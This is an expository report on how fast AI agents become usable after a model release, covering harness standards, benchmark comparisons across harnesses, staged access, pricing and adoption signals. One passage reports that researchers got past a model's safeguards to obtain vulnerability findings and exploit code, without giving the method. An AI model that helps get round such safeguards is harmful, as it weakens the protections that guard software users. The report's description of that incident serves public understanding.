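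Structured tool calling removed the need for fragile command-parsing code. Early agents described a command format in the prompt and then tried to extract the command from the model's output, so a stray sentence or missing bracket could stop the agent. On June 13, 2023, OpenAI introduced function calling, having trained its models to produce these calls. The developer now sends a machine-readable list of tools with each request, giving each tool's name, purpose and inputs, and the model's tool call comes back in a separate field. Other laboratories added similar features in their own formats, so some translation between them is still necessary.

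Connecting tools to harnesses was the next bottleneck. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) on November 25, 2024, as a common way to do this. The owner of a tool, such as a calendar or database, runs a small program called an MCP server. The harness gets a list of available tools from the server, passes their descriptions to the model, and forwards any calls to the server. Connecting 10 harnesses to 50 tools could take 500 separate pieces of software (10 × 50) without a common protocol, but takes about 60 (10 + 50) with MCP. Neither figure depends on the number of models, so a new model can use all 50 tools as soon as it runs in the harness.

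AGENTS.md, which OpenAI released in August 2025, does something similar for knowledge about a project. It is a plain text file in which programmers explain how to build and test their software and what conventions to follow, and the harness adds the file to the prompt. Anthropic's Agent Skills, an open format since December 2025, packages instructions, examples and scripts for a particular kind of work. All four harnesses in *Skill Roulette* load each skill's name and description at the start, and the full instructions only when the agent invokes the skill. Neither format depends on which model is running, so a team that switches models keeps what it has written. (The instructions may still suit the old model better.)

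None of these formats solves the problem of differing model APIs. Open Responses is a common template meant to solve it. OpenAI based the template on its own API and gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a consortium that also looks after MCP. Deutscher reports that the foundation took on Open Responses and Agent Skills on October 22, 2026. If most providers adopt the template, adding a model from an unfamiliar company could become as easy as adding the next GPT, but it is too early to tell whether they will.

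Between December 2024 and April 2025, Hugging Face, OpenAI and Google also released their own kits, called smolagents, the Agents SDK (software development kit) and the Agent Development Kit. A laboratory that makes both the model and the kit can update the kit before it announces the model, so developers don't have to wait for a volunteer to do it. Zhang and colleagues report that each of the three kits had between 14,000 and 21,000 GitHub stars six months after launch, compared with 29,012 for LangChain at the same age. If stars are a good indicator of use, the independent frameworks still matter.

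### DeepSeek Harness and release-day support

The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek took the idea of replaceable parts furthest. On August 13, 2026, it released the code of DeepSeek Harness under a license that lets anyone reuse it. According to DeepSeek, every part is a plugin, including the model connection, tools, storage and user interface, and developers can swap any of them in a configuration file without changing the source code. noze's *DeepSeek Harness* (2026) notes that even the agent loop is one row in that file. A developer could therefore replace the model or the loop and leave everything else alone.

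DeepSeek launched its harness in 2026 alongside the general availability of its flagship agent model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, according to i-SCOOP's *DeepSeek Harness turns every part of an agent runtime into a swappable plugin*. Counted from general availability, the lag for the developer's own product was zero days. But the first version was a preview for programmers, so it would not have met the "no software engineering expertise" test for a widely available agent. Amplifying's *DeepSeek Harness* reports that by November 4 the harness had a desktop app and, by DeepSeek's own count, 1.54 million daily users.

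OpenCode gives a looser bound on the wait for third-party tools. DeepSeek seems to number its releases by month and day, since the August 13 version of V4-Pro is numbered 0813. Salapa used version 1017 of V4.1-Flash and published the results before the end of October. If 1017 means October 17, OpenCode had listed the model's context limit within two weeks of its release, and may well have done so on the first day.

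### How much of an agent's ability arrives with the model?

An agent that runs on release day could still perform poorly. To find out how much developers have to build afterwards, researchers change either the model or the harness and keep the other fixed.

The first kind of comparison favors the model. The harness mini-SWE-agent gives a model little more than a command line. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of published results, reports that mini-SWE-agent solved 52.8% of SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.5. Those models came out nine months apart, and the 24-point gain required no elaborate new harness.

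The same survey suggests that the choice of harness now matters less. Scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the harness, while those for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. However, the comparison mixes two Opus models and uses figures from different teams. Scores also bunch together when a test is getting easy.

Liu and Han noticed that earlier studies had compared harnesses without checking how much a score changes when the same agent tries again. So they ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest problems in SWE-bench Verified, repeating a run changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, switching harness also changed 13%, and switching model changed 26%. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

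In one side experiment, Claude Opus 5 ran in a release of Claude Code from a year earlier, which would have come out before the model did. Its score was within one task of its score in the current version. An old harness was therefore good enough for a new model, at least when both came from Anthropic and the work was fixing bugs. With only 45 tasks, though, the test could have missed a moderate difference.

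Other studies found much larger gaps. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 general work tasks. For nine of the models, scores in the best and worst harnesses differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points, but for Qwen3.8-27B, a small open-weight model, the gap was 39.2. Li and colleagues tested 66 combinations of model, harness and benchmark and found that the ranking of models can reverse between harnesses. On difficult command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 beat GPT-6 Astra by 8 points in the OpenHands harness but lost to it by 30 in PI. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran every combination four times and found that Kimi K2.7 was far better in OpenCode than in Codex at fixing bugs, but far worse at text-heavy planning tasks.

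In Salapa's test, the most extreme, the agent had two hours to reconstruct five years of a fictional company's sales tax from messy accounting records. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 54% and micro-cc 53%, while Claude Code and Codex scored zero. Claude Code spent its first 94 minutes mostly listing and relisting the files. With Claude Opus 5.5, both Claude Code and micro-cc got almost everything right in under half an hour. Salapa built micro-cc and ran each combination only once, so the ranking of the harnesses is somewhat suspect.

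| Study | Model | Test | Worst harness | Best harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Han | Claude Opus 5.5 | 45 hard software bugs | 81% (Claude Code) | 84% (OpenCode) | 4 |
| Yao and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | 274 work tasks | 66.5 (Nanobot) | 73.1 (OpenClaw) | 7 |
| Yao and colleagues | Qwen3.8-27B | 274 work tasks | 25.9 (Goose) | 65.1 (OpenCode) | 39 |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | 63 command-line tasks | 49% (OpenHands) | 60% (PI) | 11 |
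| Li and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | 63 command-line tasks | 30% (PI) | 57% (OpenHands) | 27 |
| Zhang and colleagues, *When Agents Fail* | Kimi K2.7 | 45 software bugs | 11% (Codex) | 49% (OpenCode) | 38 |
| Salapa | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | One tax reconstruction | 0% (Claude Code, Codex) | 54% (OpenCode) | 54 |
| Salapa | Claude Opus 5.5 | One tax reconstruction | 99.9% (micro-cc) | 100% (Claude Code) | 0 |

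Yao and colleagues found that, across their ten models, stronger models tend to have smaller gaps between harnesses (a rank correlation of −0.76 between a model's average score and how much it varied by harness). Claude Opus 5 is a clear exception, with a 27-point gap that is too large to attribute to chance. A leading model in a popular harness will probably show most of its ability on the first day, with some risk of a bad match that nobody has noticed yet.

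When a model works badly with a harness, the cause is often small. In PI, a command that never finishes can hang the agent forever because PI sets no time limit by default, and Li and colleagues counted 34 runs that ended this way. OpenHands sensibly stops an agent that repeats the same failing action, but this ended 48 runs in which Kimi K3 kept leaving out a required part of an edit command. In Liu and Han's experiment with Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points. They suspect this was partly because OpenCode cut off long replies and did not continue them. Raising the length limit recovered some of the lost tasks, but the gain was small enough to be chance. A programmer could change any of these behaviors in an afternoon, so the delay comes from finding out which one is causing the trouble.

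### Home harnesses, obsolete code and agents that write harnesses

Laboratories can train a model with their own harness in mind, which might leave everyone else's agents at a disadvantage. Some evidence supports this. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which models given extra training on records from one harness lost up to 29 points in another, while the original models varied far less. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 55.4% on a hard programming test in Claude Code and 45.9% in a standard test harness, but that gap could instead mean that Claude Code was the better harness.

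Newer results make it doubtful that models perform much better in their own developers' harnesses. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code was the best harness for Claude Opus 5 on two of three benchmarks, by 3.5 and 1.1 points, but OpenHands beat it by 7.9 points on the third. Codex never gave GPT-6 Astra its highest score. A developer's harness may have more trouble with other companies' models than the developer's own models have with other harnesses. Claude Code and Codex had defaults suited to their makers' models, and Salapa had to work around several of those defaults before DeepSeek's model would run.

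More training can help when a model fits a harness badly. Li and colleagues' Polar method trains a model through existing harnesses. One model gained 22.6 points in Codex but only 0.6 in its own maker's harness, where it presumably had little left to learn. *When Agents Fail* recommends training on several harnesses for this reason. Outside developers can't train a closed model this way unless its owner offers training, so they may have to wait for the next version.

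New models also make old harness code unnecessary. Developers add it to make up for a model's weaknesses, and it stays after the weaknesses have gone. Liu and Han cite a study of 35 consecutive releases of one harness. With the model held fixed, scores did not improve significantly, but token use nearly doubled. When Liu and Han removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 still scored within one task of its usual result. Leftover code wastes money but rarely delays a new model. Replacing a whole framework is more disruptive. Microsoft's Agent Framework succeeded two older Microsoft frameworks, so developers who had built on either had to migrate before they could benefit from new features.

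Coding agents now write much of the harness code. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said in December 2025 that Claude Code had written all of his contributions to it in the previous thirty days. Agents are well suited to adding support for a new model because the provider documents the API and it is quick to test whether a call works. Once a new model runs in one harness, it can write the code that adds it to another. This could shorten the slowest programming steps from days to hours.

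Testing will not speed up as much as programming. A single command-line task in Li and colleagues' experiment could run for up to eight hours, and faster programming does not shorten that. Developers can run hundreds of tasks at once if they are willing to pay, but they still need enough runs to tell a real problem from bad luck. A coding agent could add the missing time limit to PI in minutes, but only after somebody had noticed that the runs were hanging.

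## How do access, price and restrictions change the wait?

A developer with a working harness still can't use a new model until the model's owner grants access. In 2026, some of the longest waits were for access rather than programming. Anthropic and Google each gave a leading model to selected organizations first, and a US government order cut off all users of another for almost three weeks. Once a model is available, prices and usage rules affect how many people can keep an agent running all day.

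### Who gets in first

The table gives an example of each common form of access. The delay runs from the day the first outsiders could use the model to the day anyone could sign up or pay for it.

| Who could use it at first | Example and start date | Days until general access |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Gemini 4 Argon, October 13, 2026 | 0 |
| People admitted from a waiting list | GPT-4, March 14, 2023 | 114 |
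| Selected partners | Claude Mythos Preview, April 7, 2026 | 63, for a successor with more safeguards |
| Selected partners | Gemini 4 Carbon, October 28, 2026 | 13 |
| Users of the developer's own product | o3 in Deep Research, February 2, 2025 | 73 |
| Nobody | GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026 | no release |

Google made Argon available to everyone on October 13, according to KIberblick's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026). GitHub added it to Copilot the same day, so Copilot users had no wait.

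A waiting list delays some people more than others. Toran Richards had access to GPT-4 in March, while a programmer at the back of the queue could have waited until July.

Some models are available only inside their developer's own product, as o3 was at first in Deep Research. In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced stricter terms for Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model for finding and patching software flaws. Only governments and trusted partners would get it, and only through CodeMender, Google's security agent. As long as those terms apply, nobody outside Google can put the model in their own harness.

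OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned October release. Reuters reported on September 28, 2026, that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. Shelving a model changes the release date but not the wait after release, so a forecast that counts from release won't include this kind of delay.

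### Mythos and Carbon

Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had no plans to make the model generally available when it announced it on April 7, 2026. Instead, Anthropic gave it to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, for defensive security work through Project Glasswing. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. On June 2 it announced about 150 more (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

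The public first got access to a Mythos-class model on June 9 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model that day. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners.

The wait depends on the task. People who wanted an agent to write ordinary software waited 63 days from the first preview, but those who wanted one for advanced security work could still be waiting. Security teams have to apply for the latest version, Mythos 5.2, through a verification program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

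Google used a similar approach for a shorter time. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced the model on October 28 as Google's strongest. Only selected cybersecurity teams could use it at first. According to *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026), Google promised a broad release "as soon as possible", once it had gathered feedback and improved the model's guardrails. Google opened the model to developers, businesses and consumers 13 days later (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

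Consumers had to subscribe to Google AI Ultra, which starts at $100 a month in the US. Google gave no timeline for cheaper plans (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*). So developers paying by the token waited 13 days, while people on cheaper plans faced a longer wait with no known end.

Giving partners early access doesn't always lead to an early agent. Microsoft could put GPT-4 into Bing before the model's release, but Google's partners could not offer their customers an agent that ran on Carbon, because they were not allowed to share or resell access. They got the model through Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, which has over 650 members, including governments, operators of critical infrastructure and large technology companies. The program's terms also require background checks for applicants and allow only their internal security teams to use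 the models.

### When a model disappears after release

Fable 5 was available through the API on its first day, so developers could run agents on it immediately. Anthropic suspended it three days later, after receiving a US government order on June 12 to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

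The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. Their method got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested less capable models, including some of its own and one from OpenAI, and found that they could do the same. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company argued that recalling every model with such a narrow bypass would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic had an obvious interest in restoring access, but it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process.

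The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Bove (2026) confirms the return in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. By Anthropic's dates, Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days. It returned with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, so some coding agents probably worked less smoothly than before the suspension.

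A record of only the first date would show a lag of zero days for Fable 5 and leave out all of this. Someone who wanted to start using it on June 13 had to wait 18 days. Forecasters should therefore ask whether agents will be available on a given date, as well as when they will first appear.

Other Anthropic models stayed online throughout, so a developer with a flexible harness could switch an agent back to Claude Opus 4.8. Agent Community's *Orchestration Swarms and Fable's Fall*, a newsletter for agent builders, advised readers to keep a second model or a downloadable one ready.

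A future suspension may affect only some users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need access controls based on users' nationality. If providers build such controls, a similar order could stop agents outside the US while those in the US keep running.

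The government wanted to restrict Fable 5, and it also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

### What a day of agent work costs

Most developers pay separately for input tokens, which they send to the model, and output tokens, which it produces. The daily cost of an agent is:

*C* = *n* × (*T*in × *p*in + *T*out × *p*out) / 1,000,000

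Here *n* is the number of tasks per day, *T*in and *T*out are the input and output tokens per task, and *p*in and *p*out are the prices per million tokens.

Suppose a task takes 500,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens, though real tasks vary enormously. The input is much larger because the harness resends the whole conversation at every step.

| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | Cost per task | Cost of 20 tasks a day |
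|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $4.80 | $96 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, from December 1, 2026 | $4 / $20 | $2.40 | $48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, until November 30, 2026 | $2 / $10 | $1.20 | $24 |

The comparison assumes that both models need the same number of tokens. Keverenge reports that Carbon uses more tokens than Argon because it explores problems and checks its own work. If Carbon needed twice as many tokens as Fable 5.2, it would no longer be cheaper at current prices.

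A good harness can also cut the bill by caching. The provider stores text it has already processed and charges less to read it again. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic charges $0.20 per million cached tokens. If 450,000 of the 500,000 input tokens come from the cache, the cost per task falls from $4.80 to about $1.29 (ignoring the small surcharge for storing the text). The same task would have cost $1.95 at Fable 5's launch prices, which The Decoder lists as including $1 per million cached tokens. The price of this task therefore fell by 34% from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, although the main token prices fell by only 20%.

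A price cut can widen use even if the model stays the same. Without caching, the example task cost $6.00 at Fable 5.1's prices and costs $4.80 at Fable 5.2's. If a company had 100 such tasks, with values spread evenly between $0 and $10, 40 would be worth giving to the agent at $6.00 and 52 at $4.80. If Anthropic had cut the price of Fable 5.1 by that much, the company would have had reason to use it for 30% more tasks.

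By contrast, both of Carbon's rates doubled on December 1. Under the same assumptions, this reduced the number of worthwhile tasks from 88 to 76. Real companies don't know the value of each task this precisely, and many give agents work in bulk, so they will probably respond to a price change more slowly and in larger steps.

### Subscriptions and outside harnesses

Many people pay a flat monthly fee rather than by the token. At Carbon's current price, 20 of the example tasks a day would cost $1,056 over 22 working days, about ten times the cheapest AI Ultra subscription. A flat fee can work for the provider if most subscribers use the model lightly and usage limits cap the rest, but an agent that runs day and night undermines this arrangement because it uses the model so heavily.

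In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude subscriptions would no longer cover use in OpenClaw and other outside harnesses. People could still connect OpenClaw to Claude, but they had to pay for that use separately. This made it more expensive for ordinary users to move an existing assistant to a later Claude model, which can slow broad use. It did not delay the first agent on a later model, since a developer could pay for the API on release day.

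Shortages of computing power also affect access. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic planned to include it in subscriptions only until June 22 and then charge for it through usage credits until it had enough capacity, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026). The suspension interrupted that plan. From July 20, Anthropic included the model in its Max and Team Premium plans at 50% of their usage limits. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributes this change to competition, mainly from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning that few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a plan without Anthropic's best model. Subscribers to the cheaper Pro plan still had to use credits but got $100 worth to start with, enough for 16 of the example tasks at Fable 5's launch price without caching.

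### Other rules that agents run into

Rate limits cap how much a customer can use a model in a given period, and an agent reaches the cap much sooner than a person chatting does. One developer can test a new agent within a low limit, but a company trying to give the agent to thousands of employees may have to wait for a higher limit.

Safeguards can also change which model handles a request. When a request to Fable 5.2 triggers the cybersecurity safeguards, most Claude applications send it to Opus 4.8, and they send flagged biology requests to Opus 5. Developers who use the API have to set up this fallback themselves. An agent advertised as running on Fable 5.2 may therefore use an older model for part of a job, or stop halfway if the developer hasn't set up the fallback. Teams with legitimate work in these fields can apply for looser safeguards, but this adds another wait.

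Privacy rules can make large customers wait longer to use a new model. Anthropic keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days by default to look for misuse. Some customers have contracts under which Anthropic stores nothing. Those who are eligible can keep that arrangement for now, but others may need their lawyers' approval before switching an agent to the new model.

Regional restrictions can apply to either the model or the harness. Google offers Carbon in its search engine only in supported countries, and Anthropic turned down a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos in April 2026. In March 2026, Chinese authorities restricted OpenClaw at state agencies, state-owned companies and banks over security concerns. A better model would not help those workers, since the restriction is on the harness.

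### Does staged release work?

The main argument for staged release is that it gives developers and defenders time before everyone else gets the model. In late May, according to 9to5Mac (2026), Anthropic said that models as capable as Mythos "require stronger cyber safeguards before they can be generally released". The company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before Fable 5's launch. Meanwhile, Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, which is good evidence that they used the head start, although some of those flaws may remain unfixed.

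The main objection to restricting access is that a company decides who gets a powerful tool. In its first two months, Mythos Preview was available to only about 50 organizations, many of them among the richest in technology and finance. The June expansion raised the total to around 200. Small software firms with the same security problems had to wait, and so did anyone hoping to build a competing product.

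Restrictions can also leak. A few members of a private Discord channel reportedly got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it.

Staged release also has less effect if rivals offer something similar. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it warned that capabilities like those of Mythos Preview would soon spread to other developers. Franzen reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Carbon 59 points on its general index the day Google announced it, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57 for GPT-6 Astra. Developers already had access to both rival models, so most lost little by waiting 13 days for Carbon. But a general index is a weak measure of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, the danger Google was most worried about, and Carbon may have had a larger lead there.

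Staged release probably delays public access to a capability only until any company opens a comparable model to everyone. Anthropic could keep Mythos Preview restricted indefinitely, but it could not stop OpenAI, Google or the developers of downloadable models from catching up. A forecast of when agents with a given ability will be widely available therefore has to account for all the leading developers, and a restriction by one of them should push back the date only if the others are well behind.

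## How fast does use spread, and which signals show it?

On the day a new model comes out, millions of people may be able to select it in an agent they already have. Access alone is weak evidence of how many will use it, how much work they will give it, or whether they will get more done. AI companies can see how people use their agents but publish only a small part of this data. Outsiders rely mostly on public records of programmers' activity on GitHub, and some of the most popular signals there are misleading.

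### Stars, contributors and users

Zhang and colleagues collected all 808,042 stars that the 15 agent frameworks they studied had received by March 2026, and counted the people who had contributed code to each. The ratio of contributors to stars roughly indicates how often attention turned into work. AutoGPT gained 111,967 stars in April 2023 alone, 61% of its total by March 2026. It had 1,716 contributors by then, or 9.4 for every 1,000 stars, compared with 41.2 for LangChain. (The paper's abstract gives "fewer than 9" for AutoGPT, which doesn't match its tables.)

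| Framework | Stars | Contributors | Contributors per 1,000 stars | Suspicious stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pydantic AI | 15,950 | 675 | 42.3 | under 5% |
| LangChain | 130,000 | 5,362 | 41.2 | under 5% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 19,699 | 438 | 22.2 | 5.9% |
| AutoGPT | 182,405 | 1,716 | 9.4 | 16.8% |
| Langflow | 146,655 | 707 | 4.8 | 27.7% |
| MetaGPT | 65,424 | 257 | 3.9 | under 5% |

Some stars may be fake. Zhang and colleagues flagged a star as suspicious if it met at least two of three criteria: the account was no more than seven days old, its profile was empty, or the project got at least 50 stars in the same hour. This test can't distinguish a paid campaign from a real surge of interest. AutoGPT received 1,231 stars in its peak hour, so many of its flagged stars could have come from real people who had never filled in their profiles. Langflow's flagged stars are harder to explain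 that way, because most came from brand-new accounts and the project never got more than 117 stars in an hour. Removing every suspicious star would raise AutoGPT's ratio only to 11.3, so fake stars don't account for the gap with LangChain.

AutoGPT also had many contributors despite its low ratio. Only LangChain had more, and in their first six months the two projects were fairly close, with 431 for AutoGPT and 569 for LangChain. They differed more in how many contributors returned: fewer than 35% of AutoGPT's early contributors made a second contribution within a year, compared with about 45% of LangChain's. Microsoft's Agent Framework had the highest return rate, at 69%, but at least 58% of its early contributors appear to have been connected with Microsoft, and people tend to return to a project when it is their job.

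Contributor counts still miss most users, since most people who build an agent with a framework never change the framework itself. Wang and colleagues came closer to measuring use by checking which frameworks appeared in 1,575 agent projects on GitHub. MetaGPT appeared in two, although it had 48,700 stars according to the paper's text and 59,200 according to its table. LangChain appeared in 105 and had about twice as many stars as the table lists for MetaGPT. GitHub's own count of projects that depend on each framework shows a much wider gap, with about 272,000 for LangChain and 119 for MetaGPT.

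The AI Agent Index uses a threshold of 20,000 GitHub stars as one test of public interest, but star counts can mislead. OpenAI's Agents SDK was still just short of the threshold after a year, while Hugging Face's smolagents passed it within six months despite having fewer contributors. Stars may also understate how much development work goes into finished agents. *Agentic AI Momentum Report* (Boysel, 2026) tracked 116 open-source projects for the Linux Foundation. The 34 framework and infrastructure projects had the most stars, about 1.5 million, but the 15 agent applications had the most active contributors, about 16,700.

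### Looking for agents in the code

Robbes and colleagues ignored popularity and looked for evidence that agents had worked on a project. Their sample came from GitHub projects with at least 10 stars, 5,000 lines of code and 100 commits, all of them active in the three months before they drew the sample in August 2025. They left out forks, which are copies of other projects. In February 2026 they checked the remaining 128,018 projects for traces of 63 agents. There are four kinds of trace:

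- Files that configure or instruct an agent, such as CLAUDE.md for Claude Code. A project can also keep these files private by naming them in a list of files not to share, and the researchers searched that list too.
- Commits that name an agent as author or co-author.
- Branches (separate lines of work within a project) whose names follow an agent's pattern, such as those starting with "codex/".
- Pull requests, which are proposed changes for others to review, that carry an agent's label.

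Two of the researchers checked about 400 each of the files, commits and pull requests that this search had found, and false positives were rare. None of the files, 2% of the commits and one of the pull requests were clear mistakes. About 4% of the files and 5% of the commits were borderline.

The larger problem is that it misses some agents. File traces appeared in 15,467 projects, and another 12,951 had marked commits but no file traces. The conservative estimate is the total of 28,418 projects, or 22.20%. The higher estimate adjusts for missed projects, because only 61.03% of the projects with file traces also had marked commits. If marked commits reveal the same share of agent users among projects without file traces, the 12,951 projects represent about 21,220 (12,951 / 0.6103), and the total rises to 28.66%.

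This correction could be wrong in either direction. It assumes that in every project with an instruction file but no marked commits, an agent worked without leaving its name. Some of those projects may have added the file, tried the agent once and given up, in which case 28.66% is too high. But programmers who keep instruction files out of a project may also be more likely than average to turn off the co-author line, in which case even 28.66% is too low. Robbes and colleagues think they are probably undercounting. One piece of evidence is that, of 500 projects they examined in which marked commits had fallen to zero, half later added or updated files for an agent.

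The sample is also fixed, so it contains no projects that began after August 2025. Newer projects adopt agents more often, with file traces in 26% of the youngest tenth of the sample and 8% of the oldest tenth. Adoption across all active projects in February 2026 was therefore probably higher than in the sample. The estimate is too imprecise to show whether agents had reached broad use, if that means 25% adoption.

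Many projects that adopt agents use them only occasionally. Among projects with marked commits, the median project had an agent's mark on 6.7% of its commits since adoption. This is a minimum because some agents, such as Codex, never mark their commits. About 5% of the projects with both file traces and marked commits had an agent's mark on most of their commits.

### Did better models cause the upturns?

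Robbes and colleagues could date the first trace of an agent in 26,883 projects. Growth in the number of adopters sped up at the end of February 2025 and again in mid-May, slowed from September to December, then sped up sharply at the start of 2026. They link the first two upturns to agent product launches and the last to the stronger models of late 2025, such as Claude Opus 4.5.

If they are right about the last upturn, it gives a rough figure for the wait between a model's release and broader use. January 1, 2026, came 38 days after Opus 4.5 and 21 days after OpenAI's GPT-5.2. But models and products arrived together each time:

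| Upturn | Models | Agent products and other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Late February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 24) | First release of Claude Code (February 24); agent mode in GitHub Copilot (late February) |
| Mid-May 2025 | Claude 4 (May 22) | Codex (May 16); Copilot's cloud agent (May 19); general release of Claude Code (May 22) |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 24); GPT-5.2 (December 11) | Google's Antigravity (November 18); Agent Skills as an open format (December); OpenClaw's sudden fame (late January) |

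Anthropic also cut its price per token, charging a third as much for Opus 4.5 as for Opus 4.1. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025) reports that the number of developers joining GitHub jumped when the company launched a free version of Copilot in late 2024, which suggests that price alone can bring in a lot of people.

The best evidence that the model mattered comes from people who already had an agent. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed programmers who had adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its first release. They were making many more commits than similar programmers a year earlier, but the gain shrank and then levelled off while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's best models. It rose sharply once Opus 4.5 came out. They had been using Claude Code for nine months by then, so they were not responding to its launch. As a check, Demirer and colleagues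 looked at early adopters of Copilot in 2022, when it could only complete code and its model stayed the same for months. The gain for those programmers did not grow over time.

*Better AI models enable more ambitious work* (Melas-Kyriazi) describes a study of 500 companies that used Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, between July 2025 and March 2026, and reports that better models led to more demand for AI. According to Demirer and colleagues, the same study found that people sent Cursor's agents 44% more messages per week after Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 came out, with the increase concentrated in more complex tasks. Cursor has a commercial interest in this finding, but it offered several companies' models throughout, so a new model could change while much of the product around it stayed the same. The developer Willison (2026) wrote on January 4 that these two models felt like a point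 where "a whole bunch of much harder coding problems open up". Anthropic's own figures, as Latent Space summarizes them, show the number of Claude Code users doubling in January and February.

Other evidence makes the link less clear. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, two days after Anthropic released Opus 4.1, and adoption then slowed for four months. Copilot offered Opus 4.5 from the first day, yet Robbes and colleagues describe its growth as fairly steady, whereas Claude Code's curve shows every upturn. If a better model were enough, Copilot should have turned upwards too. (Copilot was already the most widely adopted agent, and a project can adopt it only once, so this test is biased against finding an effect.)

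Codex is the clearest counterexample, because a new feature did more for its adoption than three new models. In Demirer and colleagues' data, the number of people adopting it each week jumped in early June 2025, when OpenAI gave it internet access, then stayed roughly level until the end of the year, through the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. But Robbes and colleagues found that Codex adoption rose more sharply in 2026, so GPT-5.2 may have had a delayed effect, or programmers may have come to Codex because agents were getting so much attention.

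*Who is using AI to code?* (2025), an older study, doesn't depend on agents signing their work. It trained a classifier to recognize AI-written code and ran it on more than 80 million contributions to Python projects from 2019 to 2024. Soon after major AI releases, the amount of AI-written code rose noticeably. But the data come from before most coding agents existed, and the timing alone again doesn't show that the releases caused the rise.

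Opus 4.5 very likely made existing users do more with their agents within weeks. It probably also helped bring in new users in early 2026, but nobody knows how many would have come anyway. The 38 days are best treated as one uncertain observation. A better test would take two groups of people who use the same agent at the same price and give only one group the new model. Companies routinely run such experiments but seldom publish the results.

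### Trying an agent, relying on it and getting more done

Robbes and colleagues' study counts a project as an adopter after a single marked commit. But companies often try a tool and never rely on it, and surveys that ask only about "use" don't separate the two. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) surveyed developers about both, though it covered models and not agents in particular. More developers used open models (79%) than closed ones (71%), but open models reached production, meaning real use by customers or staff, 12 percentage points less often.

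Use is also very uneven among people who have the same agent, so a feature can be routine for heavy users while most customers have hardly tried it. Cursor (2026) reports that on June 29, 2026, 81% of its heaviest users used subagents (helper agents that take on part of a job), compared with 15% of those in the middle of the usage range. Part of this gap arises because Cursor defines heavy users by how many tokens their agents consume, and subagents consume a lot.

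Newer models may also change how far people trust an agent. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that the share of Cursor users who let agents make commits without a manual step rose steeply around the releases of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. A count of users or projects would not show this change.

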